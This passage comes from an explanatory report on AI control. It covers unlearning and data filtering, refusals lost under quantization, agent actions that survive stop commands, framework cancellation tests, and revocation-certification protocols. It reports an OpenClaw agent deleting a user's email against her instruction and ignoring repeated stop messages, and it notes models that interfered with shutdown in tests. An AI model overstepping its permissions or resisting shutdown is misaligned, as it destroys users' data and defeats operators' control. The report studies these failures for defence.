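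If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer could instead prevent the model from acquiring it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to find suspect documents, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of them. The stricter version used keywords alone and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

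O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with ones that had learned the material and then undergone *circuit breaking*, a type of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on the removed subject. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on text about that subject, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards applied after training had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much for a determined attacker with good data.

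Filtering can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. Filtered models did well on questions about the removed subject when they were given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped in those cases, so the two methods complement each other, though no combination withstood every attack. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up from many sources.

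In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test subject. This did less damage to neighbouring knowledge and worked better as models grew. For their largest models, they estimate that filtering multiplied the computing power needed to learn medicine by 7,000.

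Filtering training data keeps a model from gaining an ability, so it can't revoke one the model already has. A company that discovers a dangerous ability after release would have to train a new model, which can take months. Until then, it would have to rely on outside filters, unlearning or withdrawing the model.

### Perplexity's "uncensored" model

At least one commercial service has had a similar reversal, although a restriction returned rather than an ability. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, refuses many questions about politically sensitive subjects. The AI search company Perplexity trained this behaviour out of it and released the result as R1 1776. *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, Perplexity's information page for a smaller version, reports that its score for Chinese censorship fell from 80.53 to 0.2. The weights on that page are in a 16-bit format.

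Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched that smaller version for subjects it would not discuss. When they compressed it to 8 bits, it refused to discuss ten groups of topics that the 16-bit version discussed. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model described the protests, but the 8-bit model declined to answer. They saw similar refusals through Perplexity's API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model during development but was serving a compressed one to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

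The cause is less certain. A forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, suggests that Perplexity's training had changed the weights by less than a rounding step. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have published measurements to confirm it. The failure occurred at 8 bits, so 8-bit compression isn't always safe, even though it had made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

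Other tests of the service gave mixed results. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025), published in March, found that R1 1776's answers in Chinese hardly differed from R1's. Compression may have been responsible, or Perplexity's training may have worked less well in Chinese. *R1dacted* (2025) found none of R1's usual patterns of censorship in answers to 10,030 prompts sent through Perplexity's API, possibly because the test took place after the fix.

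No company appears to have disclosed a case in which dangerous or copyrighted knowledge returned to a commercial service after unlearning. The evidence that unlearned knowledge can return comes from experiments, mostly on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Outsiders would find it hard to detect in a commercial service because they rarely know which version of the weights a company is serving.

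### Testing the version that customers use

Perplexity made the mistake of testing one version of its model and serving another. A company that has restricted a model therefore has to repeat its tests on the exact weights it will serve, and test again whenever it compresses or fine-tunes them. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, recommends compression and relearning as stress tests for the final audit before release.

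General quality checks are no substitute for testing refusals directly after a model is compressed. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a small Llama model would have passed a quality check because it gained 8.5 points on a standard quality score, but its refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points.

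Companies may compress both a model's weights and the cache where the server keeps intermediate results while the model writes. In one experiment in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), compressing the cache to 4 bits reduced a Qwen model's refusal rate from 63.2% to zero, while its speed remained plausible and didn't reveal the problem. The test record should therefore include the cache settings along with the weights and their precision.

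A useful test compares the compressed unlearned model with a compressed copy of the original. If the two score about the same on the forgotten material, rounding has erased the unlearning. But if both score poorly, compression may have damaged the model.

Fine-tuning by customers is harder to supervise because each customer creates a new version of the model. The company could run a short automatic test before activating each version and keep a filter outside the model in case the test misses something. Changes to the main model's weights don't alter the filter, but if the filter is itself a model, the company has to retest it after compressing it.

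## Agent actions that continue after a stop command

A filter outside a model can block an agent's next request, but it can't cancel an action that the agent's tools have already started. When an operator presses "stop", the software running the agent normally stops asking the model for further steps. But an email or a payment may still go out minutes later if the job has already moved to another thread, a queue or another company's server.

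The table lists five carriers of an agent's authority and where the operator has to stop each one.

| What remains | How it can act after the agent's process ends | Where the operator has to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call in progress | An outside service has received the request and completes it | At that service, if it can still cancel |
| A queued job | A worker program takes the job from the queue later | In the queue or at the worker |
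| A timer | A scheduler starts the job at the set time | In the scheduler |
| A sub-agent | It keeps making its own model requests and tool calls | At the sub-agent and any helpers it has started |
| A delegated credential | Whoever holds it can use it until it expires | At the service that accepts it |

*DelegateGuard* (2026) warns that a worker may wake up after someone has cancelled the task that created its job. Cancelling all of an agent's sub-agents isn't always enough either. Zhu and Wang point out that one of them may already have passed a message or a reservation to a program outside the group.

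Sub-agents can also outlast the agent that started them. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, its sub-agents keep running when their parent finishes or reaches its time limit. By default, each agent can have five active sub-agents, and these can start their own, down to five levels. Sending "/stop" in the chat cancels the whole group and reports how many sub-agents stopped and how many didn't. Some narrower stop commands leave the sub-agents running.

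### From request to delivery

Suppose the travel agency's assistant has to email an itinerary to a client:

1. At 10:00:00 the model proposes the email, and the agency's software puts the job in a queue.
2. At 10:00:20 a worker program takes the job and starts preparing the attachment.
3. At 10:00:30 the worker sends the message to the mail provider.
4. At 10:00:31 the mail provider accepts the message for delivery.
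5. At 10:00:32 the worker receives a confirmation.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines the *commit point* as the point after which a tool can't take an action back on its own. An email reaches this point when the mail provider accepts it.

An operator who stops the assistant at 10:00:10 can prevent the email by removing the job from the queue. By 10:00:25 the worker has taken the job from the queue, so the email can be stopped only if the worker checks for a cancellation before sending it. Ending the assistant's own process doesn't help at either time, because the worker is a separate program. By 10:00:40 the email has been sent, and the agency can only write to the client again.

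If the connection breaks at 10:00:31, the worker can't tell whether the provider accepted the message. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that revoking the agent's permission then blocks a second attempt but doesn't show whether the service completed the first. Revoking a credential also doesn't cancel a request the service has already received. The operator has to ask the mail provider what happened.

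A card payment may have two commit points. The seller first gets authorisation, which reserves the money, and then captures the payment, which takes the money. If the operator stops the agent between the two, the seller doesn't take the money, but the reservation remains until someone cancels it or it lapses. After the capture, the seller can return the money only by issuing a refund.

### Cancelling a tool in six agent frameworks

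In July 2026 Khan published tests of what six widely used agent frameworks do when someone cancels a run, a time limit passes or a paused run resumes. Each test used the smallest workflow that could reveal one fault. Ordinary functions replaced the language model, so the result depended only on the framework. The tool's "action" was to add a line to a log at the commit point.

Khan set the failure criteria in advance. A cancellation failed if the line appeared after the program that cancelled the run had received confirmation, and a time limit failed if the line appeared after the timeout notice. In the repetition test, the tool acted, the run paused for a person's approval, and the framework failed if the line appeared twice after the run resumed. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

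The table shows what the tool did in each case. "No result" means that the test didn't apply or that Khan didn't run it.

| Framework | Cancelled on a worker thread | Cancelled while asynchronous | Time limit passed | Run resumed after a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | acted late | stopped | acted late | acted twice |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | acted late | no result | stopped | acted once |
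| Microsoft Agent Framework | acted late | stopped | acted late | acted once |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | acted late | stopped | stopped if asynchronous; limit refused if not | acted once |
| CrewAI | acted late | no result | acted before CrewAI reported the timeout | no result |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | no result | acted late | acted late | acted twice |

The first two columns of results differ because of how Python runs tools. An *asynchronous* tool gives up control whenever it waits, for example for a server's reply, and the framework can stop it at those points. A *synchronous* tool keeps control until it finishes, so frameworks often run it on a separate *worker thread* to keep it from holding up everything else. Python has no safe way to kill a thread from outside, so when someone cancels the run, the framework stops waiting for the tool's result but the tool keeps running.

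All five Python frameworks let a tool on a worker thread act after cancellation. JavaScript has no such division between synchronous and asynchronous tools in these tests, but the LangGraph.js tool also acted late because promises, JavaScript's unfinished operations, can't be interrupted. A developer who replaces an asynchronous mail library with a synchronous one could therefore make the stop button ineffective without changing the button's code, and the operator would see the same button as before.

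*Airlock* (2026) lists similar limits in other tools. AutoGen, the predecessor of Microsoft's framework, cancels asynchronous tools but lets synchronous ones finish. In A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, an operator can cancel one task but has no command to cancel them all. Even when cancelling one task, success "is not guaranteed".

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports the same fault in Crewroom, a desktop agent program that Joshi built. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command, Crewroom reported an abort, but the command still finished its work in all three trials. Crewroom had passed a narrower test, which checked only that no new tool call or model request began after a stop.

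The frameworks differed most on time limits. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow its built-in limit on a synchronous tool, so the developer learns in advance that the limit wouldn't work. CrewAI reports that time ran out only after the tool has finished, when the email has already been sent. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run in the versions tested. Khan set one from the surrounding program, so those two failures are weaker evidence about the frameworks.

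Approval steps had a related weakness. Five of the frameworks can ask a person before acting, but none of them reliably held back all other actions while waiting for an answer. Khan considers this more serious than late actions, which involve only one action in progress at a time. But a single tool call can have a large effect, such as deleting every message in a folder.

### Actions that happen twice

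Both versions of LangGraph restart an interrupted step from the beginning when someone resumes it, according to its documentation. If a step charges a card and then asks a person to approve the booking, approving it charges the card again. LlamaIndex and the Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid this by saving completed work.

A crash can also make an agent repeat a finished step. Khan reported to LangGraph's developers that if LangGraph crashes while saving its progress, this may happen on one computer but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the problem.

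A developer can prevent a duplicate charge with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request. The key must be the same on every attempt. If the framework generates a new one each time it restarts the step, the payment service treats the repeat as a new order.

### Thirteen public incidents

To find out whether these faults also affect ordinary users, Khan searched the public pages where developers report problems with the six frameworks. The search found 13 incidents that directly involve a failed control. Six concern repeated execution, five approval steps and two cancellation. All 13 come from the pages for LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex.

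In one of the two cancellation reports, part of a LangGraph workflow kept running after its user had cancelled it. In the other, a LlamaIndex function kept running until it finished, even though its run had been cancelled or had timed out. LlamaIndex had passed Khan's timeout test, so passing a small test doesn't guarantee that a larger program will stop. The user may also have had a different version or setup from Khan's.

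Khan doesn't use the collection to estimate how common the faults are. LangGraph has the largest public page of this kind, which makes its faults easier to find. Some operators may also never notice a late email, or may assume it was sent before they pressed stop.

### What software built to survive crashes prevents

For comparison, Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal, a system for *durable execution*. Such a system records a job's completed steps so that the job can continue after a crash. In Temporal, a step that does something in the outside world, such as charging a card, is an *activity*.

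In the repetition test, an activity performed its action, and the job then waited for a person's decision. Khan shut down the worker program and started a new one, which rebuilt the job from Temporal's record. The action happened only once, because Temporal supplied the recorded result instead of running the activity again.

That protection begins only once Temporal has recorded the result. If a worker sends a payment and crashes before reporting back, Temporal has no record that the payment went through. According to Temporal's *Activity Execution*, the activity eventually times out and Temporal retries it according to the customer's settings. The payment therefore still needs an idempotency key. Khan's tests didn't cover this case because they allowed each activity only one attempt.

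Temporal didn't stop work in progress by itself. When Khan cancelled a job during a blocking activity, the activity still acted after the caller was notified of the cancellation. Another activity acted after its time limit, and Temporal's log recorded the completion of an activity that had already timed out. But when the cancelled activity checked in with Temporal while running, it received the cancellation and took no further action.

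These periodic check-ins are called *heartbeats*. Temporal tells developers that an activity must send them to receive a cancellation. The activity can continue after receiving the cancellation, so its programmer has to make sure it stops. Pressing the button again doesn't help, because each activity receives at most one cancellation request. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour, so Khan doesn't accuse the company of breaking a promise. AWS uses heartbeats in the same way in its Simple Workflow Service, and advises customers to plan for tasks that finish instead of stopping.

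Heartbeats deliver cancellations with a delay. In stuartccng's *Problems cancelling a running activity from parent workflow*, a thread on Temporal's forum, a user reports delays of up to 80% of the heartbeat time. If an activity must send a heartbeat at least once a minute, the delay could reach 48 seconds, and an activity sending two emails a second could send 96 more in that time.

A missed heartbeat doesn't stop the work either. Temporal marks the activity as failed and may start another attempt, but the first attempt may still be running on a computer that has only lost its connection. Both could then send the same email.

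Where an activity checks for cancellation matters as much as how often it checks. If an activity that sends 500 emails checks only at the start, all 500 may go out after the operator presses stop. If it checks immediately before each email, at most one goes out after the cancellation has reached it.

### The OpenClaw email incident

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

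Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a shorter summary because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote. She doesn't appear to have published the summary, so outsiders can't check her diagnosis.

She was also unsure about part of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent later told her, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That reply is weak evidence that the instruction survived compaction, because the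 agent could have found it in a saved copy of the chat or inferred it from her question.

Compaction doesn't explain why Yue couldn't use her phone to stop the agent. In a screenshot that Willison describes, she asks at 6:00 pm what is going on, then writes "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended its processes. Fortune reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the command in the screenshot would have spared newer messages and those on the list.

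OpenClaw treats certain exact phrases as commands to abort and passes other messages to the model as conversation. Its *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* replaced a list of six single words. None of Yue's messages would have matched that list, though the version she was using isn't public. Within days of the incident, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognised "stop openclaw" and "do not do that".

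OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists all three of her stop messages as phrases that stop a run. But the phrase has to be the whole message, so "Stop deleting my email" would apparently still go to the model. By default, OpenClaw delivers such a message the next time it calls the model, and a command that deletes mail in a loop could finish first. If the agent has started a background process, OpenClaw tells users to end it by asking the agent to run another command, so they have to rely on the agent again.

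Ending the processes worked for Yue, but the stop may not last in current versions. After a restart, OpenClaw automatically resumes recently interrupted sub-agents, even if someone killed its main process. This is useful after a crash, but it can undo an emergency stop, just as Puppet restarted Reddit's autoscaler.

### Instructions in the conversation and stops outside it

Experiments suggest Yue's explanation is plausible. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a nearly identical example, in which the summary keeps the task of deleting promotional email but drops the order to wait for permission. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails.

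*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and agents and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often reread its project files, but many of a user's instructions exist only in the conversation. Forcing models with long memories to compact earlier barely changed their scores on benchmark tasks. A company that tests only whether its agent completes tasks could therefore miss the loss of a safety instruction.

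Software can store such instructions separately and put them back in the model's context after each compaction. Joshi's Crewroom restores its rules this way. The model may still misunderstand or ignore a restored instruction, and some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests.

The table compares ways to keep an agent like Yue's from deleting email.

| Measure | What it depends on | What can still go wrong |
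|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the conversation | The model receiving and following it | Compaction removes the instruction |
| The same instruction, restored after compaction | The model following it | The model deletes email anyway |
| An exact stop phrase | OpenClaw recognising the phrase | Background processes continue |
| Ending the agent's processes | Someone reaching the computer | Requests already sent go through, or sub-agents resume after a restart |
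| A mail credential that can't delete | The mail provider's check | The agent finds another credential that can |

The restricted credential would have suited Yue's task best, because an agent that only suggests deletions doesn't need permission to make them. She could have granted that permission after reading the suggestions. This step would have taken time, but compaction couldn't have removed it.

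Khan built SoundGate for agents that need to act without a person approving each action. It is a separate program that every tool must get approval from immediately before its commit point. Once an operator cancels a run, SoundGate refuses all later requests from that run. A tool on a leftover thread may finish its calculations, but SoundGate won't let it send the email. In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked the late actions in all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each approved change.

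SoundGate can't call back an action that it has already allowed, and it doesn't certify that an agent has no authority left elsewhere. It covers only the tools that developers have connected to it. To catch any tool they forgot to connect, Khan recommends having the operating system block every network connection except the one to SoundGate. That tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to use the network, instead of sending an email after someone has pressed stop.

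## Proposals for proving that a revoked agent can no longer act

Several papers published between June and October 2026 propose ways to check whether a stopped agent still has any authority that a gate such as SoundGate doesn't cover. The most ambitious is Zhu and Wang's protocol, which either certifies that nobody can still use a withdrawn authority or identifies what prevents certification.

They call the certified condition *root-scoped quiescence*. A *root* is a source of authority, such as a travel agency that lets an agent book hotel rooms, and a *protected action* is one that has to pass a provider's check, such as the booking itself. The certificate covers one root and one of its epochs. It means that every listed provider has installed a fence against that epoch, and that

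- any protected action still pending at the withdrawal, or accepted under the old epoch since then, came before the provider's fence and has a receipt, and
- no provider can accept another one afterwards.

The certificate doesn't mean that the agent's computers are idle, since they may be working for someone else. It also doesn't reverse earlier actions, so a booking that a hotel accepted before the fence stands until somebody cancels it.

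### From the central cut to a verdict

The protocol has six steps:

1. A central ledger retires the old epoch and raises the counter. In the same transaction, it freezes a list of the services the agent's work could reach and the messages already travelling between them. After this *cut*, nobody can issue or extend a grant under the old epoch.
2. The software finds every carrier that relies on the old epoch.
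3. Each provider installs a fence at the point where it accepts actions.
4. The software traces every carrier and every message in transit to a recorded outcome.
5. Each provider signs a report on its fence, carriers and messages.
6. A coordinator combines the reports into a verdict.

Each provider can keep accepting the agent's requests after the cut until it learns of the cut and installs its own fence. Suppose the ledger makes the cut at 12:00:00 and a hotel's system installs its fence at 12:00:05. The hotel accepts a booking that arrives at 12:00:03, and has to issue a receipt for it once the fence is in place. It refuses a booking that arrives at 12:00:06. The order of entries in the hotel's own log determines whether a booking came before the fence, so the hotel's clock doesn't have to agree with the ledger's.

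Messages in transit need separate treatment. Two providers can both truthfully report that they have nothing pending while a message is on its way from one to the other. The coordinator therefore checks that three lists match:

messages sent before the cut = messages on the frozen list = messages with a final outcome

A final outcome is acceptance into a listed carrier, refusal by a fence, or expiry at an enforced deadline. The coordinator compares individual identifiers rather than totals, because the totals would still match if one message disappeared and another appeared twice.

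The verdict is finished, not finished or undetermined (Zhu and Wang's terms are "quiescent", "not quiescent" and "indeterminate").

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All fences are in place, and every carrier and message has a recorded outcome | finished |
| A queued job can still act under the old epoch | not finished |
| One provider doesn't answer | undetermined |
| One provider doesn't answer, and a queued job elsewhere can still act | not finished |

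In the last row, the live job takes priority over the missing answer because the job is a known danger that someone can deal with immediately. The coordinator never changes a verdict to "finished" just because time has run out.

### A worker with two sources of authority

In Zhu and Wang's example of a shutdown with three reassuring signals, two parties, A and B, have each authorised the remote worker. An agent acting for A reserves a hotel room and queues an instruction for the worker to complete the booking. A then withdraws its authority.

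The queued message remains after all three of A's local measures. If A instead shuts down the worker and everything below it, B's work stops too, although B has withdrawn nothing. Even then, the booking might still go through if another provider has already accepted the message.

Leaving the worker alone for B's sake creates a different risk. The worker could finish A's booking and pass it off as B's, which Zhu and Wang call laundering. To prevent this, every job has to record which authority it is using as well as which combinations of authority would be enough. For example:

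- {A}, {B} means that either party's authority is enough.
- {A, B} means that the job needs both.

In the first case, a job running under A may switch to B if B's grant is still valid. The switch requires a new authorisation decision, and the job must remain the same operation with no wider effects. In the second case, no combination without A is sufficient, so the job can't continue.

| Response to A's withdrawal | A's pending booking | B's other work |
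|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task, revoke the first token and end the local process | the worker can still complete it | continues |
| Shut down the worker and everything below it | it may survive at another provider | stops |
| Follow the protocol | the hotel refuses it after the fence, unless it has validly switched to B | continues |

### Finding out who else gave authority

A job can switch to B only if the system knows that B's grant exists and doesn't depend on A. *VERA*'s formula for who loses authority checks this, and Liu and colleagues compared it with two cruder rules. The first, which cuts off everything below a withdrawn grant, wrongly revoked the shared agent in all 320 cases where somebody else had also authorised it, while VERA's rule preserved it every time. The second, which cleans up within only one organisation, missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority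 crossed into another. Liu and colleagues ran each workflow 20 times, so these cases include many repeats.

VERA also lets an outside organisation check a revocation without contacting a central server. The organisation receives a signed roster of agents and two lists, one of agents that keep their authority and one of agents that lose it. Every agent on the roster must appear on exactly one list. An agent that keeps its authority must have an unbroken chain of signed, valid grants. An agent that loses its authority must have a signed record of every grant it accepted, and any of those grants still in force must come from another agent on the list of those losing authority.

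When the researchers left grants out of these records, the checking program rejected all 260 altered proofs. The program checked a network of 2,000 agents in less than half a second. The method relies on organisations signing honest records. It doesn't deliver the revocation to anyone or track jobs that an agent has already sent out.

In *ResidualAuth*, Choi and colleagues calculate how much history such a system must keep. Two histories can share one stored record only if they allow exactly the same sequences of later grants, revocations and uses. For N agents below the owner and r independent permissions, the record needs about rN bits without revocation and on the order of rN² bits with it.

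With 1,000 agents and one permission, this increases storage from about 1,000 bits to a million, or 125 kilobytes. A laptop can easily store that much, so storage needs don't justify keeping only a list of current permissions. It is harder to keep the record complete while agents in several organisations issue and withdraw grants.

A shortened record leads to mistakes that no amount of computation can correct. Suppose that m optional grants may or may not exist, with equal probability, and that the system retains at most b bits of information about them. If someone then asks a question that depends on one grant chosen at random, Choi and colleagues show that

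probability of a wrong answer ≥ h⁻¹(1 − b/m),

where h⁻¹ is the inverse of the binary entropy function, which measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. If the system keeps half the information, it will be wrong at least 11% of the time.

A company could use less memory by allowing each agent only one grantor per permission. But then the worker could not have had separate authority from A and B, and B's work would have stopped when A withdrew.

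### Seventeen scripted tests

Zhu and Wang built a small version of their protocol and tested it in 17 scripted cases, all of which had the expected outcome. In seven of them, an action arrived after someone had tried to stop the work.

| What the controller did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | accepted |
| Cancelled the task and made the central cut | 1 | accepted |
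| Cancelled the task, made the cut and installed a fence | 2 | refused |
| Made the cut and installed a fence, then restarted the system | 1 | refused |
| Made the cut and installed a fence while another program held an old copy of the ledger | 1 | refused |

The first three rows are a controlled comparison. In each, the worker scheduled the same action before the controller did anything, and acknowledged the cancellation before attempting the action. Only the fence changed the result. A single case in which the action went through without the fence is enough to disprove the claim that an acknowledged cancellation, or a central cut alone, always prevents later actions.

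The protocol succeeded in all 17 test cases, but Zhu and Wang chose the cases and decided in advance what should happen, so the tests show only that their program follows their design in those situations. They also wrote a separate checking program, which got the same results in all 17 cases and rejected 44 records they had deliberately falsified. This makes it less likely that a simple programming error produced the results. But if Zhu and Wang overlooked a kind of failure when they designed the protocol, both programs could miss it.

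The tests didn't involve any outside service. The "actions" were harmless entries in a local file, so the tests don't show whether a hotel or mail provider could install the required fence, or how long a shutdown across many companies would take.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested part of the problem under more realistic conditions, using 16 rented computers and Keycloak, an open-source login server. Keycloak sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver had to pass it on to four *gateways*, programs that check an agent's tool calls. The researchers then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

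The receiver still confirmed that it had stored the revocation, but its four gateways had not received it and allowed all 112 calls that reached them, out of 225 in total. The result was the same in all 30 rounds on each of two separate installations. The share was about 50% because half the gateways in the test depended on the broken connection, so it isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail.

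When the revocation reached the gateways, a live AI agent made 31 more calls, and the gateways refused them all. When part of the revocation was missing, the agent made 344 calls, which caused 145 changes to files and databases. An agent whose calls are refused may give up early, while one that still has access keeps working, which increases the damage from a missed revocation.

The same researchers built a monitor that waits for every gateway to confirm the revocation and also checks files and databases for changes. They compared it with simpler rules on eight cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that accepted the receiver's confirmation wrongly declared the other seven complete. A rule that waited for every gateway to confirm was still wrong in five cases, because some calls had already gone through or the evidence about their effects was incomplete. The full monitor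 made no mistakes in these cases. If it records a forbidden change, its verdict stays "violated" even if a missing confirmation arrives later.

### Permissions that expire during a task

An agent has less authority to revoke later if its permissions end as soon as it no longer needs them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, applies this idea to agents that write software. His system, PORTICO, sits between the agent and its tools and follows a written contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later and which events end each temporary permission.

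One test task is to add a timeout setting to a program. The agent starts with access to one source file and its tests, then discovers that it has to change a second file. PORTICO checks the contract and issues a *handle*, a temporary reference that works only for that file and the permitted kind of access. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. The file's name is still in the agent's conversation, but the agent can't open the file without a new handle. PORTICO also ignores the agent's claims to have finished and relies on events such as the result of a test that the system itself started.

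Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never ended them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent tried to use an expired permission, PORTICO refused in all ten runs and the other system allowed it in all ten. In a separate test, PORTICO blocked all six attempts to write to files through expired handles, and the other system allowed all six.

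These results are less impressive than they look because the comparison system lacked the one feature that would have refused the request. They confirm that PORTICO's expiry mechanism works and didn't stop the agent from finishing those tasks.

In other tests, agents succeeded less often under PORTICO's restrictions. On tasks that often required extra files, agents using PORTICO succeeded in 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for agents given a fixed list of allowed tools and files. On real software projects, they succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, compared with all 42 when permissions never expired. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave the agent no way to get it back. For a task that can't do much harm, a company might reasonably prefer the higher success rate.

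PORTICO handled one request at a time in these tests. If an agent makes several calls at once, PORTICO may approve one just before the permission ends, and the call may take effect afterwards. To prevent this, the system has to check the handle again just before the action or keep the permission in force until the call finishes. Santos-Grueiro reaches a similar conclusion in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026). Revocation notices helped agents obey the rules, but a revocation can arrive after an agent last checked for one, so the service still has to check the agent's authority at the moment of the action.

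### Routes that nobody listed

All of these proposals depend on *complete mediation*, the principle that every protected action must pass a check. Zhu and Wang's certificate covers only the services and routes on the frozen list. PORTICO can't stop a command that bypasses it to reach a file, and the gateway monitor in Liu and colleagues' experiment covers only the gateways on its list. If an agent has another way to act, each system can work as designed and still report a shutdown that is incomplete.

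In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes running into this problem with Kafka, software that passes records between programs. His first model treated a revocation as complete once every server had deleted the permission to write. To test this, he paused a request that had already passed its permission check, then released it after all the servers had applied the deletion. Kafka wrote the record in all ten trials.

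The deletion had worked, and a proof based on the model would have been logically correct. But the model only covered steps up to the permission check, and the action happened later, when Kafka wrote the record. Santos-Grueiro then added a gate that blocks new requests under the old permission and delays the report of completion until earlier requests have finished. In ten further trials, no record appeared after that report.

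Santos-Grueiro found similar gaps in other software. NATS, another messaging system, reported that no messages were stored or waiting, but in all 30 trials a program that had already received a message went on to publish its result. Kubernetes saved an object in all 30 trials after an administrator had revoked permission to create it, because the request had already passed the permission check. He arranged the delays deliberately, so the trials show that these failures are possible but not that they are common.

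More rigorous proofs wouldn't fix an incomplete list of routes. Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that his conclusions follow from the routes in each model, but Lean can't detect a missing route. His own tool, EffectBound, returns "unsupported" if there isn't enough evidence about a route in the model, but it doesn't detect routes that nobody has recorded either.

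A company can reduce this risk by blocking every network connection it hasn't listed. Khan's network block around SoundGate does this, but only on computers the company controls. If the agent has given a token to another company's server, that server can use the token over its own connections, which the block doesn't cover, so the service the token gives access to has to refuse it.

### Services that can't be queried or blocked

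Listing a service is not enough if the service neither reports pending work nor provides a way to stop it. Suppose the travel agency's agent sends a request to a hotel's booking system, and the agency then revokes the agent's authority. If the booking system has no status page, no cancellation command and no deadline after which old requests lapse, the agency cannot tell whether the request is still pending or stop it.

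Zhu and Wang prove that no checker can reliably tell whether the shutdown is finished. The hotel's system may have dropped the request, or it may confirm the booking tomorrow, and the agency has the same evidence either way. A checker that reports "finished" is wrong if the booking is still pending, while one that never reports "finished" misses the case where the request was dropped. Waiting doesn't help, because the hotel's system has no known deadline. The correct verdict is "undetermined", and a single service with no known deadline can keep an entire shutdown in that state indefinitely.

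The agency has better options before it sends the request. It could route all booking requests through its own gateway, which would check the agent's epoch immediately before forwarding each one. After a revocation, the gateway could refuse any request it hadn't yet forwarded. Short-lived credentials would help only if the hotel's system checked them again before confirming a booking. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only if there is a trusted clock and a known limit on clock errors and delays.

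Sometimes the service has the necessary control but the agent's tool leaves it out. GitHub's own programming interface can refuse to merge code that has changed since someone reviewed it. The GitHub tool for AI agents that Santos-Grueiro tested didn't offer this check, and in a controlled run it merged a different version from the one reviewed. He also traced one control through each of 20 operations, from the service's own interface to the version available to agents. Eleven kept the control intact, two omitted it, two weakened it and five moved it to a different point in the process. A company dealing with an unresponsive service should therefore check the service's full interface before concluding that it can do nothing.

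If no control exists, the agency must assume the booking may still go through. It could call the hotel or block the payment card. Zhu and Wang allow a company to escalate or contain an undetermined shutdown in these ways, but not to relabel it as finished.

Staff need a report that separates what the company knows from what it doesn't. According to Zhu and Wang, a 2026 technical note by Moon Lee of the RISU Institute, *From Revocation to Closure*, organises the evidence under authority, execution, commitments and operational state, and describes how to check it against a stated standard. The check could show that a company has proved that an agent's token no longer works but has no evidence about the agent's pending bookings. The method only checks evidence that others have collected, so it can't replace a protocol that installs fences.

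The IETF draft *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), which is not an adopted internet standard, distinguishes receiving an instruction, enforcing it and observing its effect. For the hotel booking, a report that made these distinctions would state that the hotel received the request, the agency has revoked the agent's authority, and nobody knows whether the hotel will still confirm the room.

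## Who may restore access, and how a shutdown is tested

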